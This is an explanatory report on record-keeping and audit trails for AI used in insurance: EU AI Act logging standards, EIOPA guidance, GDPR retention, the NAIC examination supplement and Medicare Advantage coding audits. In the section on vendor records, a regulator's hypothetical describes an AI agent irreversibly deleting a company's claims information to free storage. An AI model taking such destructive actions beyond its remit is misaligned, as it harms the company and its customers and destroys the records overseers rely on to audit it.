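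According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the forthcoming international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical foundation, and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the Act. In June 2026 the international standard had reached its final draft, and the European draft had just entered enquiry, the stage for comments and a vote by national standards bodies. The catalogue entry for the European draft, titled *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date. Even if CEN, the European standards committee, meets that date, insurers will have only about six months to adapt. Under an exceptional procedure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), drafts can skip the final vote after a positive enquiry, and comments from the enquiry are held for the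 next version. If the European logging standard takes this route, its first edition may keep defects that reviewers have already found.

### Does Article 12 reach the source page?

Suppose the pricing tool's log records that version 4.1 of the model processed the applicant's file at 10:05 without an error. The summary mentions diabetes, which could only have come from an entry on page 87. Article 12 requires enough logging to make the system's functioning traceable. Does the insurer also have to log page 87 as the source?

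On a narrow reading, it does not. CEN's draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The draft does not define traceability by what an applicant would need to dispute a sentence. The log entry for 10:05, with some information on the system's performance, might be enough. The draft's examples of events are changes in inputs, accuracy, resource use, security status and data quality.

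The structure of Article 12 supports this reading. The article expressly requires biometric systems to record the matched input and the database used to check it, but it has no similar rule for systems that extract facts from documents.

The broad reading starts from the requirement that traceability be "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". A tool meant to extract facts from medical records can fail by stating a false one, and reviewers could not detect that failure from a log that does not let them compare the tool's statement with the record. Article 12 also requires logging that helps identify situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. An invented diagnosis that makes health insurance unaffordable could plausibly be such a situation.

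*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) makes the related argument that logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are "conformance-insufficient" where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. It focuses mainly on the interaction between the reviewer and the system, not on the source page. But if Article 12 covers how an underwriter used a summary, there is little reason for it to exclude the evidence the underwriter had available.

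aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide, takes a middle position. It maps Article 12 to a log of each use of the model, from which engineers can identify inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. For the applicant, this would lead an auditor to the right medical file, and someone would then have to search it for the diabetes entry.

The narrow reading will probably prevail if CEN's definition survives, because most companies will want the legal protection of a harmonised standard. The draft still leaves some room for more logging, since providers must decide how much traceability the system's purpose requires and analyse its hazardous situations. An insurer that took false diagnoses seriously in that analysis would have good reason to log the retrieved passages and page numbers. Regulators could remove the doubt by requiring AI that summarises records about a person to log the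 source location of each factual statement. An auditor could then quickly check whether the evidence supports each statement.

### EIOPA's opinion on other insurance AI

For private claims handling, the more relevant text is the *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025), which the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) addressed to national supervisors in August. According to the law firm William Fry, it covers insurance AI that the Act neither prohibits nor classifies as high-risk, and it explains how existing insurance law applies to these systems without adding new requirements. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, lists the main sources of that law as the Insurance Distribution Directive, the DORA rules on digital resilience, and Solvency II, which governs insurers' finances and management.

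Under the opinion, insurers should keep documentation and records throughout an AI system's life. An annex contains a documentation template. Burning Cost (2026), a blog for insurance pricing specialists, calls it the closest any regulator has come to a worked example for non-life pricing models. The blog also predicts that the opinion will affect British insurers in EU groups, because a group is likely to build one framework to the strictest standard that applies to it.

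Like US insurance examiners, EIOPA is mainly concerned with how a company governs its systems. Good model documentation would help an auditor understand the tool that summarised the rehabilitation patient's record, including how the tool was tested and its known weaknesses. The documentation would not by itself show which page the figure of 50 metres came from.

Supervisors can use the principle of proportionality to ask for more. The Actuarial Association of Europe argues in a note on the opinion, AAE (2025), that governance should depend on the insurer's size and complexity and also on the effect on customers. A tool that sorts incoming post needs little documentation, but one that influences whether a patient stays in a clinic should need a record of each case. The opinion gives national supervisors considerable freedom, so one could use it to ask for such a record, while a supervisor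 in another country might settle for much less.

EIOPA (2025) said it would follow the opinion with more detailed analyses of particular systems and further guidance where appropriate. According to the website Agent Liability, EIOPA surveyed insurers on generative AI in February 2026 and found that two-thirds were using or piloting it, mostly at the proof-of-concept stage, and that governance lagged behind adoption. If these figures are right, insurers are still choosing what to log, and following guidance now would cost them less than correcting systems after deployment.

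### How long the GDPR allows insurers to keep logs

A log that identifies the source page for a diagnosis contains health data, which has extra protection under the GDPR. The GDPR allows companies to collect only the personal data they need, and to keep it in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires. An auditor would like the insurer to keep everything the model received and wrote, but every extra copy increases the risk that an applicant's diagnosis will leak.

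The AI Act does not override these limits. The Omnibus restates that the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from specific exceptions such as processing data to correct bias. Data protection law also takes precedence over Articles 19 and 26 where it provides otherwise.

The six-month minimum creates little conflict with the GDPR, which permits companies to keep personal data when another law obliges them to. An insurer that wants to keep logs longer can do so to defend legal claims, but it needs a defined purpose and period, and the possibility of a future audit is not enough. A period based on the time customers have to challenge a premium, with an extension for disputes already under way, would be much easier to justify.

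CEN's draft could require longer retention for some medical software. Under the draft, where a hazard can cause irreversible harm, logs must be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. If a program misses a tumour on a scan, it may take years for anyone to discover the error. Harm from an excessive premium is usually easier to reverse because the insurer can refund the money, unless the applicant went without cover and missed treatment.

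Supervisors have not settled on a single retention period for AI logs. The French data protection authority, CNIL, recommended in 2021 that organisations generally keep logs of access to personal data for six months to a year, and longer if they can justify it. That recommendation predates the AI Act and mainly concerns security, but it is a sensible starting point for a French insurer. Similarly, according to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the draft ISO/IEC standard limits long-term storage to logs that companies need for regulatory or legal purposes, restricts access, and includes user identities only where privacy permits.

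Insurers can reduce the conflict by logging only a page number and a fingerprint of the passage, much as Ojewale and colleagues propose, and leaving the passage in the underwriting file. This avoids copying the diagnosis into the log, but the log remains personal data as long as the insurer can connect it to the applicant.

The GDPR also gives a person who disputes a decision the right to a copy of their personal data. The rehabilitation patient could use this right to request the LLM's summary, and probably the logged passages about them, even though the AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply to the claim. The insurer has to provide only the data it still holds when the request arrives.

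## US insurance examinations: the NAIC AI Risk Evaluation Supplement

State insurance departments are the main supervisors of insurers in the United States. They license and examine companies. A financial examination checks whether an insurer can pay its claims, and a market conduct examination checks how it treats its customers. The heads of these departments work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which writes model rules and shared examination handbooks. The model rules have no legal force until a state adopts them.

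AI is already common among the insurers that state regulators examine. In a survey by 16 states, 84% of health insurers reported using AI or machine learning, according to the NAIC.

The NAIC adopted a Model Bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for using AI responsibly that covers governance, risk management, internal controls, oversight of outside suppliers, data lineage and record retention. Fred Karlinsky, an insurance lawyer, told regulators in June 2026 that 25 states had adopted the bulletin, according to the meeting's minutes (NAIC, 2026).

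The NAIC has drafted the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a set of questionnaires that examiners can use alongside their existing handbooks to find out what a company actually does, rather than what its written programme says it intends to do. The supplement was called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool until mid-2026 (NAIC, *Meeting Summary Report*, 2026). The questions below come from version 5.0, which NAIC (2026) published in the papers for a meeting at the end of August. The NAIC planned two more versions before the end of the year, so the final wording may differ.

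### The four exhibits

In Exhibit A, the insurer enters how many AI systems it uses in each of 13 areas, how many of them are recent, and how many models have a direct impact on consumers or a material financial impact. Utilization review has its own row. The form separates generative and agentic models from generalized linear models (GLMs), statistical formulas that insurers have long used to set prices. Agentic models work through several steps towards a goal without a person's input at each one. Regulators use the second part of the exhibit to request an inventory with each model's name, use, effects and level of risk before any controls.

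Exhibit B covers the governance programme and comes as a narrative or a checklist. In the narrative, the insurer explains who maintains the programme and how they report to the board. For systems with a direct consumer impact, it also explains whether there is a human in the loop, how staff find and resolve errors, and whether the company cut jobs when it introduced the system. The checklist has 16 topics, such as consumer complaints and employee training, and the insurer gives the document and page number where its programme covers each. The form has no place to cite the page of a medical record that led to a denial.

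Exhibit C has 15 items on each high-risk model, including its limitations, its testing and any action authorities have taken over its use. The insurer sets its own criteria for "high-risk". Exhibit D lists 24 types of data, from aerial images to voice analysis, with a further row for anything else. All medical data share one row. For each type, the insurer describes how the model uses the data and states whether they come from its own records or a named vendor.

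| Topic | Wording in version 5.0 | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources (Exhibit D) | "Describe how the AI Model uses this data" | Which documents the model received for a particular claim |
| Change history (Exhibit C) | "AI model name and version number"; "Model Implementation Date" | Which versions ran earlier, and when |
| Testing (Exhibit C) | "Last date of model testing", with a discussion of validation and monitoring | The individual cases the model got wrong |
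| Vendor systems (Exhibit B) | A request to discuss the "validation and testing procedures" for systems that vendors supply | Whether the insurer can obtain the vendor's logs |
| Vendor systems (Exhibit C) | "Is the Company able to modify the AI model as necessary?" | Whether the vendor can modify it without telling the insurer |

The gap on change history is the easiest to fix. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*, an article on the August meeting, reports that regulators were interested in change histories, but version 5.0 does not request one. Suppose the insurer in the rehabilitation case completes Exhibit C in September and lists version 4.2 of its summarising model, implemented in July. Because the insurer ended the patient's coverage in March, the examiner can't tell from the form which version wrote the summary. A dated list of every version used since the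 last examination would solve this, and most companies could produce one quickly if they had kept track.

A version number also leaves out much of what shapes an output. Edin Imsirovic, an analyst at AM Best, a credit rating agency that specialises in insurers, told the working group in August that a modern AI system may include the prompt, retrieved information, memory, tools and permissions as well as the model. He cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which models performed 59% better on simulated cyberattacks, without retraining, when testers let them use 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) instead of 10 million. An insurer that rewrites its prompt could get very different summaries from version 4.2 and still give the same answer in Exhibit C.

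### The pilot and the revisions

Twelve states began piloting version 4.0 of the supplement in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. They could adapt it to each company. Some added its questions to market conduct or financial examinations they had already planned, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire. By 1 June at least one state had reached Exhibit C, while others had sent nothing because they were waiting for an examination to start. Regulators from the twelve states held calls nearly every week and took training in data science.

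This flexibility helped test the questions, but it makes the answers hard to compare. A company that fills in a questionnaire outside an examination may face no follow-up, whereas one under examination knows that the examiner may inspect its files next. If the first company gives vaguer answers, that difference may be the reason, rather than the wording of the questions.

The working group used feedback from the pilot to revise the supplement for version 5.0. It added definitions of an AI model, agentic AI and direct consumer impact because companies had been unsure what to count. It also made the request for a model inventory explicit and added the page references in Exhibit B, along with questions on how the company ensures that its models are explainable and how it oversees models from vendors. These additions make it easier to check what a company writes about its governance, but none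 of them concerns the records of individual decisions.

The plan was to publish version 5.0 for 30 days of comment in September and version 6.0 for 14 days in October, then consider version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's fall meeting in mid-November. As of early December 2026, it was unconfirmed whether members had adopted it there. The NAIC's *Exposure Document Index*, its list of drafts out for comment, did not include the Supplement then, but this could mean either that it had been adopted or that it had been delayed.

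### "A human is in the loop"

At the August meeting, Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, asked Imsirovic whether insurers were starting to put their AI procedures in writing. Imsirovic replied that he had learned mostly from conversations and had not seen much documentation. The most consistent answer he got to questions about governance was that a human is in the loop.

This is one analyst's impression, and AM Best has no official process for collecting such information. But companies have good reason to impress the agency that rates them, so more of them would presumably have shown him strong written evidence if they had it.

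The answer also leaves out what the human does. Imsirovic gave the example of a system that extracts information from medical records, where a person still decides but the output matters a good deal. The reviewer needs enough information, time and authority to question the result. In the rehabilitation case, the reviewer signed the decision 26 minutes after the software saved the summary, which is long enough to open a few cited pages but not to read a 400-page record. If the summary had no page references, the reviewer could hardly have checked it, though the insurer could still truthfully report that a human was in the loop.

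Imsirovic listed four areas in which a company should be able to show more than a policy:

- Inventory. The company knows which decisions each system touches and how much the system can do on its own.
- Validation and monitoring. It has the tests and approvals from before the launch, and it can show what it did when monitoring later found a problem.
- Human oversight. It can produce an example in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process.
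- Vendors and agents. It can see a vendor's change, test the effect, stop the system and return to a safe version.

He added that a monitoring dashboard is weak evidence if it never leads to any change. For agentic systems, he wanted logs that let the company reconstruct each action.

Version 5.0 covers the inventory well and the testing partly. On human oversight, Exhibit B only requires the insurer to discuss whether there is a human in the loop, which invites the answer that Imsirovic keeps hearing. Examiners would learn more by asking how many AI outputs reviewers checked last year and how many they changed. These counts would also be more useful than a single example, because any large insurer can find one case in which somebody overruled the software.

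Human involvement does not guarantee a better decision. According to NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026), Florida's commissioner, Michael Yaworsky, described a health insurer that compared its usual claims process with an almost fully automated one and got more accurate results from the automated one. Most people he discussed it with still preferred substantial human involvement. The minutes give no figures and do not name the insurer, so the comparison is weak evidence by itself, but it gives examiners a reason to review the decisions themselves as well as who signed them.

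### The industry's objections

Insurers objected to the pilot before it began. In a joint letter in December 2025, trade groups for life, health, property, mutual and reinsurance companies complained that it was voluntary for regulators but compulsory for companies, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. They also feared penalties for "negative" findings. The NAIC later set an end date and surveyed companies for their views, but it did not rule out penalties, and its pilot plan (NAIC, 2026) leaves states free to take other regulatory action on AI. A company that fears punishment will have its lawyers write the answers, which makes a pilot less informative.

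The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), whose members hold 93% of the US life insurance industry's assets, made the most detailed case. Its main complaint about burden concerns Exhibit D, which it called an overly burdensome manual process in comments on version 2.0, published by NAIC. In July 2026 it again asked the working group to drop the exhibit or limit it to high-risk systems. Regulators kept the exhibit for all models but removed a column that made companies repeat the same information for each type of data. Examiners can also delete rows that don't matter for a line of business.

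The ACLI is right about tracing a decision, because an entry such as "medical data, internal" doesn't help anyone find the page a decision relied on. But Exhibit D has another purpose, which is to help regulators look for unfair discrimination. They need to know whether a pricing model uses education or ethnicity, and a list of data types is a reasonable place to start. Limiting the exhibit to high-risk models would weaken that check as long as insurers decide which models are high-risk.

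The ACLI also wanted companies to be able to send the same submission to several states. Under version 5.0, an insurer can refer to answers it has already given any state, and regulators may accept them if they are still current. The insurer can also offer its existing AI inventory in place of Exhibit A.

On confidentiality, regulators replied in early 2026 that states would rely on their examination authority, according to minutes published by NAIC (2026). Under Version 5.0, insurers' answers are to be kept confidential "consistent with the requesting state's relevant authority", and regulators are to cite the laws that protect them. The protection may therefore vary between states. An insurer that receives the questions outside a formal examination would be sensible to ask which law applies before it replies. Confidentiality also means that the rehabilitation patient will probably be unable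 to see the insurer's answers about the system that summarised the patient's record unless a court orders disclosure.

The longest dispute is over scope. The ACLI argued that the definition of an AI system is broad enough to include fixed formulas, and it wanted GLMs and similar transparent models left out. It cited the European insurance authority EIOPA, which had concluded that the risks of such models come mainly from governance and business practices, and less from the model's structure. That is an odd reason to exclude them from the Supplement, which is largely about governance. The working group kept GLMs in, reasoning that they can also cause unfair discrimination, but gave them their own columns in Exhibit A so that an examiner can set them aside. This is a sensible compromise, because anyone with the formula and the inputs can recalculate a GLM's result, which makes its past decisions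 much easier to check than an LLM's.

Companies also asked the NAIC to separate the questions for financial examinations from those for market conduct. Regulators defended a single tool at a meeting in December 2025. According to minutes published by NAIC (2026), one argued that financial risk and harm to consumers are inextricably linked, and Miguel Romero of the NAIC said that departments lacked the resources for two tools but might split it later. The ACLI had also asked the working group for a smaller change, the removal of "Legal/Compliance" and "Producer Services" from the areas in Exhibit A, and neither is in version 5.0.

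### Following one denial through the answers

Suppose the insurer in the rehabilitation case answers every question fully and honestly, and an examiner tries to trace the sentence about walking 50 metres unaided.

In Exhibit A, the examiner finds one generative model in the utilization review row, with the use case "summarises medical records for reviewers". Exhibit B refers the examiner to the page of the AI programme that requires a human decision on every denial. Exhibit C gives the model's name, current version, vendor, known limitations and last test date. Exhibit D shows that the model uses medical data. These exhibits describe the system, but the examiner can't use them to identify the patient's claim, the medical record page that supports a sentence in the summary, the prompt, the original summary or the reviewer's edits.

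The model might not get even that much attention. Under version 5.0, a model has a direct consumer impact if it automates a decision or augments one, meaning that it suggests an answer or advises the person deciding. The NAIC classifies systems that provide information without suggesting a decision as "support". An insurer could argue that a summary only supports the reviewer, leave the model out of the consumer-impact columns and rate it as low-risk. Insurers can enter "support" as a model type in Exhibit C, so an examiner could still insist on full answers, but only after noticing the model in the inventory. The definition of direct consumer impact should cover any system whose output a reviewer relies on to deny care, because a false fact in a summary can end coverage just as a bad recommendation can.

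Version 5.0 of the Supplement also has no question on whether an insurer logs individual AI outputs or how long it keeps them, so the answers won't show whether those records exist. The Supplement doesn't require insurers to keep such records either, because the NAIC states that its questions about AI programmes are not meant to impose new requirements. An insurer that deletes every draft summary after a week could complete all four exhibits without mentioning the deletions.

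The NAIC designed the Supplement to help examiners decide where to look next. An examiner who learns that an LLM summarises records for utilization review can select a number of denials and request the files. The NAIC's Market Regulation Handbook has a chapter on sampling. If the insurer stored each summary with links to the source pages, the examiner can check in minutes whether a page supports the sentence that cites it. If the insurer stored only the signed decision and the medical record, the examiner has to search the whole record, which might run to 400 pages. The examiner may find a detail missing from the decision, such as a walking frame, but will not learn whether the model or the reviewer left it out.

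A small addition to Exhibit C would bring this test forward. For each high-risk model that affects claims, the examiner would pick one adverse decision, and the insurer would produce the source pages, the model's original output, the version and prompt, and the reviewer's changes. The examiner has to choose the decision because a company would choose one that makes it look good. A single case would quickly show whether the company can reconstruct a decision at all, and would add much less work than Exhibit D, but it can't establish how often the model is wrong.

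### Records that vendors hold

The exercise would be hardest for an insurer that rents its AI system, because the vendor may hold everything except the finished summary. Examiners can learn the vendor's name from Exhibit C and how the insurer supervises it from Exhibit B. They don't learn how long the vendor keeps its records or whether the contract lets the insurer have them.

Imsirovic warned that contract terms such as testing rights and notice of important updates can be hard to obtain. When many insurers depend on one vendor, each sees only its own part of any problem. For example, ten insurers might each notice a few odd summaries and attribute them to chance, while the vendor could see from its logs that the same fault affected all ten.

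In June, Eric Ellsworth, who represents consumers at the NAIC, called the result for customers the "nobody home" issue. Responsibility is spread over several business units and vendors, and no one knows enough about the system to solve the customer's problem. Mary Jane Wilson-Bilik, a lawyer on the panel he was questioning, pointed to a Colorado law, SB 26-189, which requires companies to designate a trained person with authority to override consequential automated decisions. That person would still need the vendor's records to judge whether an override was justified.

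A separate NAIC working group is drafting a framework for supervising vendors directly, but it covers only data and models used for pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, such as home and car policies. It would not cover the vendor of a system that summarises medical records for health claims. The working group received 11 comment letters on the draft in the summer. Some commenters said vendors cannot control the compliance they would have to attest to. Others raised the confidentiality of filings and the need for an objective definition of a "material change" to a model. That definition matters most for an audit trail, because without it a vendor could treat a new underlying LLM as routine maintenance and report nothing. The working group published a revised draft on 16 November 2026, with comments due by 30 December.

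Agentic systems add the risk that the software itself destroys the records. At the August meeting, Nevada regulator Gennady Stolyarov gave the example of an AI agent that irreversibly deletes a company's claims information to free storage space. Imsirovic was most worried about companies new to the technology, which may introduce it without thinking through such failures. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping claim files and logs where the agent has no permission to delete them, which an examiner could check in an afternoon.

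In November 2026 the insurance department of California, one of the pilot states, announced its own survey of insurers on AI, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The survey covers how insurers use and govern AI, what part outside vendors play and how AI affects insurers' operations. Responses are due by 30 December, after a public online workshop on 15 December that will also discuss insurers' responsibility for vendor-supplied technology. The department will use the results to decide whether it needs further safeguards, transparency standards or guidance.

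The department sent an earlier California survey on automated decision tools to more than 50 property and casualty insurers, according to JD Supra. It kept individual responses confidential and reserved the option of publishing combined results. If it does the same this time, the most useful figure it could publish would be the share of insurers that can obtain their vendors' logs for a single claim.

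## Medicare Advantage payments: tracing each diagnosis code to a medical record

The four NAIC exhibits don't require an insurer to link any decision to a page, but the US government does require that link when it is paying. Medicare is the federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the benefits, and the government pays them a monthly amount for each member that rises with the illnesses the insurer reports. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, can ask for the medical record behind any diagnosis that raised a payment.

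Medicare Advantage covers 35 million people, according to AHIP, the insurers' trade association. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, estimated in January 2026 that the government pays $76 billion more than it would if the same people were in traditional Medicare. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS Takes Aim at Upcoding* attributes part of the difference to upcoding, which means reporting members as sicker than their records justify. Insurers dispute the figure. MedPAC's chair, Amol Navathe, defended it at an event held by the insurers' lobby in September, according to Pifer Parduhn (2026), *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*. Payment totals can't show which diagnoses are wrong, so someone has to read the medical records to find out.

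### From a visit to a payment

In a hypothetical case, a 74-year-old woman with chronic heart failure sees her cardiologist in May 2025. The cardiologist examines her, changes the dose of her diuretic and signs a note. The practice assigns the diagnosis code I50.22, chronic systolic heart failure, and sends it to her insurer with the claim. The insurer then reports the visit and the code to CMS in an encounter record.

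CMS's payment model sorts codes into categories of illness, and each category adds a fixed amount to the member's risk score. In the 2026 model, heart failure of this kind adds 0.360 for an older person who lives at home and isn't on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. CMS multiplies the score by a base rate that depends on the county and the insurer's bid. At a base rate of $1,000 a month, the code adds $360 a month, or $4,320 for 2026, before adjustments that CMS applies to every member's score. The insurer gets this money regardless of how much her treatment costs.

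One qualifying visit is enough to trigger the payment, and a second heart failure code of the same severity doesn't increase it. But the diagnosis must be recorded every year. If nobody records her heart failure in 2026, the insurer loses the payment for it in 2027, even though she still has the disease. Insurers therefore have a fair reason to search charts for conditions that doctors forgot to code, but they also have a strong incentive to report conditions that patients don't have.

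An insurer that finds a diagnosis this way submits a chart review record. A linked record ties the diagnosis to an encounter the insurer has already reported. An unlinked record is not associated with any specific service, as Georgetown CHIR explains. CMS therefore has to ask the insurer which visit produced the diagnosis.

In January 2026 CMS proposed to stop counting diagnoses from records not linked to a visit when it calculates 2027 payments, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Proposes CY 2027 Growth Rate and Changes to Risk Adjustment* (2026). CMS estimated in its *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Advance Notice* (2026) that the full package would raise payments by a net 0.09%, or just over $700 million. The burden would have fallen unevenly because UnitedHealth, Cigna and Humana use chart reviews heavily and most smaller insurers hardly use them, according to Meyers, an expert quoted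 in Bloomberg Law's *Medicare Proposal Seeks to Limit Insurer Tactic, Extra Payments*. The proposal is sensible because it makes insurers identify the visit before they are paid, while the evidence is fresh, rather than years later in an audit.

### The audit, step by step

CMS's main check is risk adjustment data validation (RADV), which Analysis Group (2026) describes as a sampling method for ensuring that patient records support the submitted codes. An audit of the woman's insurer would go roughly like this:

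1. CMS picks a contract, the unit under which an insurer offers its plans, and draws a sample of members with at least one diagnosis that raised a payment. Under a plan it announced in May 2025, it would take between 35 and 200 records per contract, depending on the contract's size.
2. The insurer collects records from doctors and hospitals and submits those it thinks support each sampled diagnosis.
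3. Reviewers check whether each record qualifies. It must come from a hospital stay, a hospital outpatient visit or a face-to-face visit with a physician or another accepted professional, in the year before the payment year. An outpatient note needs a signature and credentials. A laboratory result or an X-ray report on its own doesn't count.
4. Certified medical coders read the record under the standard coding guidelines and decide whether it supports the category of illness.
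5. If no record supports the category, CMS recalculates the member's score without it. For the woman's heart failure, the insurer would owe $4,320. If the record supports a milder condition that also carries a payment, the insurer owes the difference.
6. The insurer can ask for reconsideration, then a hearing, then a review by the head of CMS.

Unlike the other rules discussed so far, RADV tests evidence support for each diagnosis separately. It does little to check where the code came from, because the insurer may submit any qualifying record from the year. If software took "heart failure" from a misread scan, and a different doctor treated the woman for heart failure in October, the October note supports the code. The payment is fair because she was ill, but the audit won't expose the faulty software.

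The audits are also slow. When CMS announced its plan in 2025, it still had to finish audits for 2018. The doctor's note should still exist, because Medicare Advantage insurers must keep their records for ten years, far longer than the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for logs. But the retention rule predates today's coding software and doesn't mention prompts, model versions or the passage the software highlighted.

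### Projecting a sample to the whole contract

Suppose the woman's contract has 50,000 members who could have been in the sample, and CMS draws 200 of them at random. The payments for these 200 members are based on 600 categories of illness, and the medical records don't support 60 of them, an error rate of 10%. If each unsupported category added $3,000 to the payments, the sample contains $180,000 in overpayments, or $900 per member. Projected to the whole contract, this is 50,000 × $900 = $45 million. Without projection, the insurer repays only the $180,000 found in the sample.

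Another sample of 200 would give a different average, so auditors usually claim less than the central estimate. If the overpayment varies between members with a standard deviation of $2,000, the standard error of the average is $2,000/√200, or about $141. The health department's inspector general uses the lower end of a 90% confidence interval, which here is $900 − 1.645 × $141 = $668 per member, or about $33 million. A method CMS published in 2012 used the lower end of a 99% interval, which gives about $27 million.

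Projection also magnifies the reviewers' mistakes. If a coder wrongly rejects one $3,000 diagnosis in this sample, the central estimate rises by $750,000. An insurer facing projection therefore has good reason to contest each rejected diagnosis.

### Whether projection is lawful

CMS currently has no valid rule for projecting RADV results. Its 2023 rule allowed it to project results from payment year 2018 onwards and dropped a discount called the fee-for-service adjuster, according to RISE's *Federal judge vacates 2023 RADV final rule*. Humana sued, and on 25 September 2025 Judge Reed O'Connor of the federal court for northern Texas vacated the rule. He ruled on procedural grounds and did not address the rule's substance, according to the actuarial firm Milliman. The court has therefore not held that projection itself is unlawful.

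The dispute was mainly about the adjuster, and the insurers' argument for it is stronger than it first sounds. CMS calculates the value of each diagnosis from traditional Medicare claims, which also contain unsupported codes. Suppose 100 patients in traditional Medicare have a code for an illness, but only 90 have the illness. Those 90 cost an extra $5,000 each, and the other 10 cost nothing extra. The model sets the code's value at the average, $4,500. An insurer with the same mix receives 100 × $4,500 = $450,000, which equals the extra cost of its 90 sick members. If an audit then removes the 10 unsupported codes at full value, the insurer is left with $405,000 and loses money, even though its coding is no worse than traditional Medicare's.

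An insurer with 20 bad codes in 100 has 80 sick members who cost $400,000, so it has received $50,000 too much. An audit without an adjuster would recover $90,000. The adjuster should therefore reduce the repayment but not cancel it. This arithmetic assumes that every unsupported code belongs to a healthy patient, but some belong to sick patients whose doctors write poor notes.

CMS supported an adjuster in 2012 and later abandoned it, using reasoning and evidence that many people criticised, according to Health Law Advisor's *Texas Court Strikes Down CMS’s RADV Rule*. The judge gave weight to the insurers' reliance on CMS's earlier position, finding that companies which had operated under it from 2018 to 2023 could face "enormous unforeseen costs" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Court Vacates CMS’s 2023 Final Rule on RADV Audits*).

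The government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, where the issue is whether the judge was wrong to decide for Humana without a trial, according to Georgetown Law's *Humana Inc. et al v. Kennedy et al*. The appeal appeared to be still pending in early December 2026. A group of academics backed the government in March, in Arnall Golden Gregory's *Brief of Economists and Health Policy Scholars as Amicus Curiae* (2026). CMS could also write a new rule that answers the court's criticisms, according to Groom Law Group's *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results*.

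On 16 November 2026 CMS proposed changes to RADV as part of CRUSH, a larger anti-fraud package. CMS expects the changes to bring in about $9 billion per payment year on average, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). That estimate only makes sense if CMS plans to extrapolate from the sampled records or to review vastly more of them. With about 550 contracts and at most 200 records from each, an audit year covers at most about 110,000 records, and $9 billion would be more than $80,000 per record. Vaidya's *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud* (2026) reports that CMS expects the whole package to save $90 billion over a decade. The audits appear to account for most of that, since ten payment years at $9 billion would come to nearly the full amount.

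Comments are due by 19 January 2027, and nothing changes until CMS issues a final rule. The proposal would also require Medicare Advantage insurers to refer suspected fraud to CMS, according to NCPA's *CMS issues proposed rule on program integrity for Medicare, MA, Medicaid, CHIP* (2026). That requirement should help against clinics that invent diagnoses, but it looks less useful when an insurer's own chart search adds them.

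### What the inspector general has found

The health department's inspector general runs separate audits. The latest, from September 2026, cover HumanaChoice and UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that the auditors found both plans frequently exaggerated how sick their members were, leading to almost $180 million in overpayments over two years.

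Two earlier reports show how much the error rate depends on the choice of sample. For a 2021 report on a Humana contract, auditors drew 200 members, whose payments were based on 1,525 categories of illness. Medical records did not support 203 of these, or 13%. The auditors credited Humana for 37 categories that the records supported but the company had not submitted, and still estimated a net overpayment of at least $197.7 million for 2015.

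For a 2023 report on an Aetna contract, auditors examined only diagnoses they already suspected were wrong. Medical records did not support the diagnosis in 155 of 210 sampled cases, or 74%, where a case is one member in one year. Because the sample was limited to suspect diagnoses, the 74% is not an estimate of the share of all Medicare Advantage codes that are wrong. The estimated overpayment was at least $25.5 million for two years, far less than Humana's, because these diagnoses make up a small part of the contract.

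A typical suspect diagnosis is an acute stroke on a doctor's office claim for a patient who had no hospital stay that year. Usually the patient had the stroke years ago and the note records it as a past event, so the word "stroke" appears in the record but doesn't support the code. In these audits, a second coder reviews any diagnosis that the first rejects, and if they disagree, a physician decides. The inspector general can recommend a refund, but CMS decides whether to collect it.

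### Software on both sides

Insurers and their vendors use software to find diagnosis codes. The software turns scanned charts into text, picks out phrases that suggest an illness, and suggests any codes the insurer hasn't already submitted for that member. A coder reads the highlighted passage and accepts or rejects the suggested code, and the insurer submits the accepted codes. Other tools work before the visit and alert the doctor that a patient may have an uncoded condition. Older products matched words and applied rules. Newer ones use LLMs, which interpret phrases such as "no evidence of" more accurately but can also produce a diagnosis that isn't in the chart.

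Vendors generally present these tools as help for certified coders, who make the final choice. This protects against invented diagnoses, because the coder can see the passage, but it does little to correct a search that looks for codes to add and not for codes to remove. Cigna paid $172 million in 2023 to settle claims that included this problem. The government alleged that Cigna submitted new codes its coders found in chart reviews but did not withdraw earlier codes that the same reviews failed to support.

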